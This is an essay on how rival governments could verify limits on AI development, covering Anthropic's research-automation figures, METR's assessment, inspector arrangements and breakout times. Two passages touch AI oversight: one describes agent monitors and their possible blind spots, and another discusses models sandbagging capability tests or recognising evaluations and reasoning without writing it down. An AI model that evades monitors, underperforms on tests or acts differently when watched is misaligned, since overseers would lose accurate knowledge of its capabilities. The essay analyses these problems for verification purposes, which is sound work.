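To measure how much of its research AI does, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated in more than 90%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. None of the work had reached AL5.

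These shares are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose research steps happen one after another and the shares measure time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people and AI together would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. The steps that AI can't speed up then limit the overall pace, as OpenAI notes about its own counts of code and experiments.

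Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard rating method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. One company could rate a project AL3 and another could rate the same project AL4, and an inspector would need the underlying messages to decide which rating was right.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) explains that the oversight measure has three parts: how much agent activity the monitors cover, how quickly they react, and how many cases they pass on. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated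 review, and people saw about 50 of them.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Inspectors could find out which by secretly planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor stops. They would also have to ask about agents on Anthropic's other platforms.

For the third measure, Anthropic calculated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. The company chose the week and decided what counted as safety. A rival government would care more about how the company split its compute between customers, internal research and training, which inspectors could partly check against network and power records.

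### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment is the nearest thing to a trial of deep access. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw much of what a treaty inspector would want, according to METR's own list, which Mowshowitz reproduces:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
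- training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys, code counts and documents on autonomous research
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out the most sensitive topics

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from AECI scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty.

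The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because METR included newer models that the company had not released. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. An evaluator who saw only public models would have had weaker evidence that anything had changed.

The evidence from staff was much less useful. Employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's reliance on a small staff survey. Code counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times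 as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

METR's text, published in German by uncutnews as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"), explains why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster than in that period, the same scores would show an acceleration of 1.5, not 1.9. But further automation could also push the true figure up. Two governments using such a ratio would have to specify the baseline years in their agreement.

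Anthropic sets its own threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. A comparison with Rodriguez's account in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* shows that METR's best estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, with a range extending well to either side. After eleven weeks of unusually good access, a treaty body could not have proved or ruled out a breach of a limit set at that level.

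### What a rival could expect to learn

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

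Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". China's evaluators would work for the kind of competitor he had in mind. METR is also more welcome at AI companies than any foreign agency would be. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

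Anthropic let METR publish the rate of improvement and withheld mainly the reasons for it. Rival governments could start by sharing the same kind of information. Every three months, each leading company would report when it finished its strongest internal model and how that model scored on agreed tests. The other side could work out the pace of improvement without learning which algorithm or training method produced it.

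Drawing conclusions would require several reports. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a rise of three points in one quarter could be noise. Full assessments like METR's could supplement the reports, but they would be slow. A single team that spent eleven weeks at each of eight companies would need about 20 months, and Anthropic finished three models in about four months.

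### Whether the tested model is the model in use

A developer could show evaluators one model and use another. To prevent this, developers could deposit a commitment to a model's weights whenever they finish or change the model. Evaluators would test only weights that match a commitment. Recomputing randomly chosen jobs with the same weights, or checking a proof from a tool like FlashProve, would then show whether the developer had used the tested model.

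The same weights can perform very differently, because a company can give its model more time to reason and better tools, or run thousands of copies that work together. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that companies devote 10,000 times as much compute to their own use of AI as ordinary users get. Evaluators should therefore test the model with the tools and budget that the company's researchers use, and check those settings against the job records.

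A matching commitment also would not reveal a stronger model that the company had never mentioned. METR learned of Models 2 to 4 because Anthropic told it about them. Between rivals, evidence of such a model would have to come from interviews and from records of training compute that the declared models don't account for.

Companies now want high scores on capability tests because customers compare them. Under a limit on capabilities, they would want low scores, and could get them by training a model to refuse or fail certain tasks. Evaluators could briefly train the model on similar tasks to see whether the ability returns quickly. They could also compare its test results with its work inside the company. If it solves research problems there that it fails in the test, the company would need to explain the difference.

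The model may also recognise the test and behave differently without any instruction from the company. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls. In Kaplan's example, Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, but the models' growing awareness of evaluations makes the improvement harder to interpret. Inspectors can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tests that reuse real internal jobs would be harder to recognise, but they would expose more of the company's research.

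### Evaluators, state inspectors and open research

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace AI development. The company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like the three above. McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan.

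China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, already allow regulators to inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. The provider must cooperate, and officials must keep its trade secrets confidential. The rules exclude research that a company has not turned into a service for the public in China, so they would not apply to an unreleased model that speeds up a laboratory's own work.

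| | Embedded evaluators | China's inspection powers | Plan A's open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Independent organisations | Chinese regulators | Anyone |
| Unreleased models | Yes, under Anthropic's plan | Outside the 2023 rules | Yes |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, unless a law requires access | No | No |
| What a rival government gets | Published findings | Nothing directly | Everything |

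An agreement would need elements of both existing approaches. Washington could give embedded evaluators a legal right of entry, so that a company could not end their access after a bad report. Beijing would have to extend its inspections to internal research and let someone outside the Chinese state see the results. Otherwise Americans would have to rely on the Chinese government's word, and Chinese officials on the word of American non-profits invited in by American companies. The two groups of evaluators could begin by measuring the same openly published models. If their scores differed, they could find out why before either side had to risk exposing its secrets.

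Plan A's open research would have no redactions, so outsiders could examine the causes of a speed-up as well as its size, and thousands of them could look for mistakes that one team would miss in eleven weeks. McCandlish's objection is strong while companies are still racing, because every published improvement would help all of them go faster. It would be somewhat weaker under a working limit, since declared developers could not use what they learned to exceed it. A secret project could still do so, using the world's best methods. Governments would therefore need good evidence that no large hidden cluster existed before they opened the research.

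## Who inspects and how secrets are protected

Many checks on chips, computing jobs and models require someone to enter a rival's sites or handle its data. The host government will want to know who that person works for and what information they will leave with.

### Three kinds of inspector

For thirteen years, starting near the end of the Cold War, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked departing trucks for missiles banned by the INF Treaty. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare this arrangement with creating a new inspection organisation or giving the task to an existing one. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. An existing organisation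 could be one such as the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.

An Uppsala University database covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for two-party treaties. Two governments can arrange mutual visits, but 100 governments would have to arrange them for 4,950 pairs. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

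| Who inspects | Precedent | Advantage for the United States and China | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries inspect each other | INF Treaty | Needs only two governments; each trusts its own staff | Hosts will suspect every inspector of spying |
| A new organisation | OPCW | Staff from third countries can help settle disputes | Slow to set up; must earn both sides' trust |
| An existing organisation | IAEA | Experienced inspectors and established procedures | Little expertise in AI chips; other members gain a say |

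In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and INF (53.7). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, although the weapons it bans are extremely dangerous. Wan and colleagues think the two superpowers got strong rules because each had the same incentive and ability to demand them.

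The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they rate the rules rather than how well inspectors catch cheaters. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, which used IAEA inspectors, also scored 48.8, so an existing organisation can have strong powers. But for a first agreement between two countries, both sets of data favour mutual inspection. A small joint secretariat could hold the declarations, and engineers from a third country could help settle disagreements between the two sides.

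Each government would also inspect its own companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and warns that legal and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before technical limits do. Foreign inspectors could repeat a random sample of the domestic visits. If American officials had falsified 20 of 200 inspection reports, and Chinese inspectors repeated 20 of the visits, they would have almost a 90% chance of repeating at least one visit with a falsified report.

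### Monitoring networks and borrowed nuclear tools

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation instead of extra duties for the IAEA. It would work in three layers:

- A monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any readings that companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a member's request, and make routine visits to the most important ones.
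- Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

Remote monitoring comes first because organisations have used it eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other have. The proposal includes automatic triggers for inspections because governments have rarely demanded challenge inspections of a state protected by a great power.

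Automatic triggers for inspections would spare the United States and China from having to accuse each other publicly, but false alarms could be expensive. If the network checked 200 sites every month and 1 in 100 checks wrongly raised suspicion, inspectors would make 24 unnecessary visits a year. The parties could limit the number of visits each year and let the host answer written questions before a visit.

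All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven that ban concealment, come from two-party treaties. This suggests that a similar rule would be easy to include in a US-China agreement, which could forbid roofs or covers designed to hide a data centre's cooling equipment.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. She gives three examples of how feasible they would be for AI:

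- An open-source database is highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific articles and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent.
- Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility because it depends on companies' willingness.
- A full hardware inventory for each data centre has low feasibility because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

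The low rating for inventories is based on an international regulator collecting the lists. The United States and China could instead each collect them under their own laws and exchange them confidentially, which makes an inventory more feasible between the two countries than worldwide.

### Countries beyond the United States and China

American companies design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the high-speed memory the chips need. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies joined an agreement, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips.

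MIRI discusses a halt to AI development. Countries outside such an agreement could overtake its members, attract their researchers or host their secret projects. An agreement that only required reports would give companies less reason to move abroad. A first monitoring agreement could therefore begin with two members, though a limit on AI development would need many more.

Acting alone, the two governments could declare the chips on their own territory and those their companies use abroad. But they could not send inspectors to a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, or require a third country's cloud company to report its customers. Daley treats his two-party agreement as a simplification because a real one would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services.

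For the INF Treaty, five allied countries that had agreed to host American missiles signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors. Countries that host large American or Chinese computing clusters could follow this model and admit inspectors to those sites without joining the main agreement. These countries should come first because their sites could already be hosting undeclared training runs. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would become more important if negotiators wanted to check or cap chip production.

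### Why inspections also reveal weaknesses

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom limit their weapons partly because inspections that show compliance can also reveal weaknesses. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why such limits are rare, because a government could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

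Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model in which one state might arm secretly and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount on future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheater loses once the cheating is known. G is the gain from successful arming, and k is the cost of trying.

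Suppose that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. To deter cheating, d must be at least 37.5% if p is 20% and at least 71% if p is 30%. A faster route to a decisive weapon therefore requires much closer monitoring.

There is also a maximum, because the more inspectors see, the more the inspecting state learns that it could use in a conflict. Past some point, it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. If that point is d = 50%, a deal is possible in the slower case but not the faster one. If access revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible in the model, because the two sides could monitor as closely as they needed.

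In the model, arming is a waste that both sides would like to avoid. AI development also earns money and produces useful technology, so the benefit of restraint may be smaller than it is for missiles. This difference matters more for a cap than for an agreement that only requires reports.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how the trade-off can mislead inspectors. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use these inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries in doubt about Iraq's weapons and contributed to the 2003 war. A government that refuses access may therefore be protecting secrets unrelated to the agreement.

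The trade-off between verification and protecting secrets is worse where a site holds other secrets and where the state is generally closed. Chinese officials may therefore fear the same inspection more than American officials would, although the leading American companies have more technical secrets to lose. According to an analysis from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, mutual transparency about key strategic capabilities is likely to be difficult in the near term.

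### A data centre with commercial and military customers

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how cooperation changes when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Data centres do badly on two tests that Daley draws from the paper: how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into civilian industry.

A hypothetical site in Virginia has 50,000 chips, equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and draws 100 megawatts at full load. It normally draws 70 megawatts, 50 for commercial customers and, in separate rooms, 20 for the US armed forces. Chinese inspectors ask for hourly power readings to check for undeclared training runs.

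American officers object that if military use jumped to 50 megawatts for three days, the readings could reveal to Beijing that the armed forces were planning an operation. The United States instead offers monthly averages and closes the military rooms to inspectors. The jump would raise the monthly average by only 3 megawatts, which rounding could hide. But rounding could also hide a three-day training run that used the same extra power and performed about 3 × 10^24 operations. The closed rooms leave a larger gap, because the 10,000 chips normally in use there could perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

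Chinese analysts then try to fill the gap by comparing the averages with satellite images, job advertisements and equipment purchases. Daley warns that such comparisons can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing. American officials have to consider what future software could infer from the stored data, so they assume the worst and offer less. Critics in Beijing point to the 6.2 × 10^25 operations that nobody can account for and demand entry to the military rooms. Although neither government has cheated, each now has better arguments for refusing the other's requests.

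### Ways to protect secrets, and their limits

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, a host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to see. In Virginia, the host could open all the commercial rooms and let inspectors check only the power and data cables entering the military ones. If the host instead let them into five of the 20 military rooms, chosen at random, and one of the 20 held an undeclared job, they would have a 25% chance of choosing that room. They might still miss the job if the host had covered the equipment. Moving the military work to another building would make the commercial part easier to inspect, but inspectors would still not know whether the new building held undeclared jobs.

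Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected part of the chip and gives only yes-or-no answers, for instance on whether the chip is training a model, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). One answer reveals very little, but inspectors could learn a lot by combining several. If they could ask whether the military rooms were using more than some number of their 10,000 chips, and change the number each time, 14 answers would give them the exact figure. The agreement should therefore set in advance which questions inspectors may ask and how often.

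Chinese experts have shown interest in this approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by CISS, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Cryptography can do this for some narrow claims, but not yet for a large training run.

Publishing the power readings after 90 days would protect most military operations, but would reveal a 90-day training run only after it had finished. A computer at the site, checked by both sides, could keep the exact readings private and send an immediate alert only if they matched an agreed pattern. The two sides would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept, because Beijing would learn from each alert that something unusual was happening.

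Vaynman's later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), uses the term "demonstrable control" for a government's ability to limit what the other side collects and to confirm that the limit worked. A host can fix the direction and resolution of a mounted camera, but it cannot stop an inspector from looking around or remembering, even if it chooses the inspector's route. Familiar or even outdated equipment is often best, because both sides know what it can do and its owner can explain it without revealing secrets.

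AI tools do badly by this standard, because it is hard to show what an algorithm will infer from the data. Simple programs are easier to control. Lawfare points out that all parties can inspect the code down to the byte, and that programmers can design it to keep only what the task needs. OpenMined, a non-profit, tested the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute by running mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. These partners had no reason to sabotage one another, so the test is little evidence of whether the method would withstand hidden changes to the hardware, which a rival state might attempt.

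**Audits of what inspectors keep.** Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check how monitors handled its data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but doubts that it proves much about a whole agreement between hostile states. Limiting what inspectors store also makes it harder to use old records in later checks. If the host kept the full records and inspectors kept only hashes, a cheating host might destroy the originals and call it an accident.

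Audits cannot make inspectors forget what they have seen or control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people who gathered intelligence, and both governments quietly accepted this. The United States and China would also have to accept some spying through inspections, and should aim to keep it below what each already expects from the other's satellites and agents.

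### Joint technical work before a treaty

In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of US and Chinese experts, start by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, "frontier training is safe" is too vague, but "this hall ran only model M in March" is specific enough. The paper describes three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Visits and embedded evaluators seem to count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proof-based, and network taps and chip registers as infrastructure. In Virginia, inspectors could use oversight in the commercial rooms, infrastructure at the boundary of the military rooms, and proofs for a few declared jobs. Shih and colleagues also want research and development that both countries trust, which is different from one country building good equipment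 and presenting it to the other.

Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts and want technical work to begin even if a political opening seems unlikely. Bucknall and colleagues assessed which areas of AI safety research rivals could share and found verification methods and protocols particularly suitable, so verification may be a good subject for such an exchange. Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case, which in Virginia would mean treating every closed room as a secret training site.

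Nuclear security provides a working example. Official US-China cooperation in the field has stalled, but NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, met Chinese arms control and nuclear security experts near Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026. The group has met several times since 2018. It keeps experts in contact but cannot open a military site or promise that either government will use its ideas. An AI group would need contacts in both governments from the start so that officials could turn successful tests into policy.

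Daley suggests starting with separate national tests or unofficial joint ones, in short cycles that participants can revise. Each test should measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. A panel trusted by both sides could handle sensitive results and keep the methods for cheating secret. A first project could use a rented hall with invented customer data and a mock military room. Each country would try to learn more than the rules allowed, which would test the protections against spying as well as the detection of undeclared jobs.

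*The Scramble*, an essay on preparing to pace AI, argues that complex systems for mutual verification can wait until an interim deal brings more money, and that governments would not trust them at first anyway. This is a reasonable objection to perfecting cryptographic proofs now, but a weaker objection to joint tests of simple equipment, because governments can build trust in a tool only by testing it.

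Others expect little from a binding agreement. Matt Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which the US and China each reduce risks at home for their own reasons while continuing to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to an arms-control deal. Joint testing fits both views if participants do not have to promise that a treaty will follow. But with parallel action alone, each government would have to rely on what the other reports about its enforcement at home.

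### Who would pay for and staff the work

The simplest arrangement would be for each government to pay its own inspectors and for the host to pay for changes to its sites. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large founding members to bear most of the early costs, because small countries have less money and weaker intelligence services. It also suggests rewarding new members with access to the group's computing power for approved uses.

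At first, the equipment would cost more than the people. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the Virginia site's chips would be worth roughly $3.1 billion, and monitoring equipment at 1% of that price would cost $31 million. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What a US-China AI safety channel should include"), the US government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

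Hiring may be harder than paying for equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty engineers at $500,000 each would use up the American testing centre's whole budget. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which forces out experienced people. An AI inspectorate could keep a small permanent staff and borrow specialists from universities and companies for short periods, but it would have to bar them from inspecting their employers' competitors.

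The two governments would also need people who can speak for them. IAPS wants separate groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists under its proposed incident dialogue, for civilian and military matters. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

China has broad power over its technology companies but no single body equivalent to the American testing centre. Lee and Hedlin describe responsibility as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and others. Before an American inspector could visit a Chinese site, Beijing would have to decide which of these agencies could grant access and whether that agency could overrule objections from the military or the security services.

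## Turning monitoring into a verified limit

Once each government knows who can open a site to foreign inspectors, the two countries could move in five steps from the incident channel of September 2026 to a cap on training runs.

| Step | What must be true first | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Companies must report serious incidents to their own government; both governments define an incident the same way | Notices and drills arrive within the agreed time |
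| Declarations | National law lets each government collect the data; both use the same units; Washington promises not to use the inventory to prosecute smugglers | Each side can explain most gaps between the declarations and its own estimates |
| Joint trials | Each country offers a hall that runs a public model on invented data, and lets the other try to cheat there | Measured rates of detection, false alarms and leaks |
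| Routine inspection | Both sides have accepted the access rules and the inspectors; the baseline inventory has a known margin of error | Inspectors get in on time, and hosts accept what they take away |
| Enforceable cap | Cheating takes longer than detection and response; both governments know what follows a breach and prefer a shared cap to a race | Regular reviews find that these conditions still hold |

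The two governments have not finished the first step. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding but include no verification or enforcement. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills on the subject have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord with AI companies sets no reporting deadline.

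Some steps can overlap. Joint trials in a few halls do not need a national inventory, so they could start before the declarations do. The two governments could rehearse the cap for a year before it takes effect. Developers would report as if the cap applied, and inspectors would judge each run, but a breach would have no consequences. The rehearsal would expose unclear definitions and honest mistakes, but it would reveal little about determined cheating, because nobody would yet have a reason to cheat.

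Some think governments could skip most of the steps. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. The article argues that this could verify even limits on automated AI research without new technology, and that little secrecy would be lost because states can already steal most of what they want.

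Inspecting whole labs would probably be the quickest way to check the companies that both sides know about. But a company's records don't cover work done elsewhere, and the article treats counting hidden chips as fairly simple, although estimates of smuggled chips differ by hundreds of thousands. Inspection would also expose more than theft does, because theft is partial and uncertain and inspectors would see everything. Whole-lab inspection is therefore best kept for an emergency in which both governments already want to slow down.

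### The stages in Plan A and in the MIRI draft

In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, the AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A starts with an American president who already wants a deal, while the six stages in the MIRI draft start with governments that have agreed on very little. Scher and colleagues call those stages one hypothetical path.

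| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| First move | Joint control over the supply of new chips | Leaders' declaration, including a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI cyberattacks |
| Monitoring | Both countries locate existing chips and move them to sites that the other can audit | Limited declarations, then yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large runs |
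| Testing | One to two years to prepare the technology | Trials of chip-use checks while diplomats negotiate the limits |
| Limit | A ceiling on capabilities that rises at the same pace in both countries | A ban on runs above 10^24 operations, with restrictions on research |
| Later stages | A pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts; superintelligence around 2040 | Work on safety for as long as it takes, then superintelligence |
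| Other countries | Join later, with little say | Take part in talks from the first stage |

The MIRI stages have no dates, and Scher and colleagues do not specify what would justify moving from one to the next. Plan A has dates because it expects any deal to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the record of nuclear agreements as a reason to expect this. START and its successor lasted a few decades, but the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to achieve the deal's purpose within a decade or two, while the MIRI agreement has unlimited duration.

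MIRI's order of political commitments is more realistic for a first agreement, because each one requires only a little more than the last. Plan A's order is better for the physical work, because it starts with new chips, which will soon provide most of the world's AI computing power.

### How long a breakout takes

Breakout time is how long a party that starts cheating would need to exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a country has one million H100-equivalents. If inspectors track 98.5% of them, the share the AI Futures Project thinks possible, 15,000 remain untracked.

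A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at top speed, and runs at 40% of that speed, completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. The hidden chips together complete 5.2 × 10^23 a day and reach 10^26 in about 193 days. If developers learn over the next year to train the same model with one-sixth of the compute, a gain between the threefold and tenfold yearly estimates given earlier, the hidden chips would then need about 32 days.

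| Share tracked | Hidden chips | Days to train the model now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 29 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 58 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 98.5% | 15,000 | 193 | 32 | 5.4 |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 579 | 96 | 16 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2,894 | 482 | 80 |

To keep the breakout time at 193 days, inspectors would have to track 99.75% of the chips after one year and 99.96% after two. Better tracking alone can't maintain that breakout time for long, because a cluster of 15,000 H100s draws only about 21 megawatts, and satellite analysts already miss many sites several times that size.

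The tracked share of chips also has to include smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If China kept a tenth of them hidden and could connect them, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 44 days.

Detection and response must together take less time than the breakout. Under the MIRI draft, a government suspected of a violation has five days to explain itself, and it must open a site within 24 hours once the governing council approves an inspection. With two days for that decision and six for the visit and analysis, the procedure takes 14 days. If stopping the run takes another 14, the inspecting side has 165 days to notice a 193-day breakout but only four days to notice a 32-day one.

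To have a 90% chance of noticing within 165 days, monitors need about a 34% chance each month. To have the same chance within four days, they need about a 44% chance each day. Periodic declarations and occasional visits might achieve the monthly rate. No method described so far could achieve the daily rate against a hidden site, so the cap would have to come down before efficiency gains shortened the breakout to four days.

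Hidden chips are also the slowest route to 10^26 operations.

| Route | Chips available | Days to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster | 15,000 | 193 |
| Forbidden run at a large declared site | 100,000 | 29 |
| Open withdrawal from the agreement | 985,000 | 3 |

Declared sites need continuous records that raise an alarm within days. Monitoring would reveal an open withdrawal almost at once, but could not stop it. A government that wanted to leave would be deterred mainly by knowing that its rival could leave too.

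Plan A estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its own chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is compatible with a 193-day breakout, because one forbidden training run would not give a country a decisive advantage. A government that worries about who wins the race can accept slower detection than one that thinks a single model above the cap could cause a disaster. Negotiators should decide whether they want to prevent a decisive advantage or any single model above the cap before they argue about inspections.

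### What counts as adequate verification

Engineers can calculate that the chance of detection within 165 days is 90%, but they cannot say whether that is good enough. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, an arms control scholar who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

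In the test-ban debates, for instance, one concern was that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and concluded that nobody could verify a ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of building the cavity and the consequences of being caught. Both sides used technical claims that did not by themselves establish their conclusions.

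US policy has varied in the same way. In January 2005 Paula DeSutter, the US official in charge of verification, said the United States must be able to detect a violation early enough to reverse it or deny the violator its benefits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Bush Administration and Verification*. Yet in 2002 the United States had signed a treaty with Russia that had fewer than 500 words and no verification provisions. DeSutter agreed that the treaty failed her standard but thought this mattered little because relations with Russia were friendly. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises officials to admit when effective verification is not achievable, since a country may still judge an agreement to be in its interest.

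Because verification cannot be certain, the peace research institute SIPRI asked how much evasion would be militarily significant. Governments can answer this in advance by setting the size of violation that matters, the probability of detecting it and the deadline for doing so. The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections this way. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that matters and aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month.

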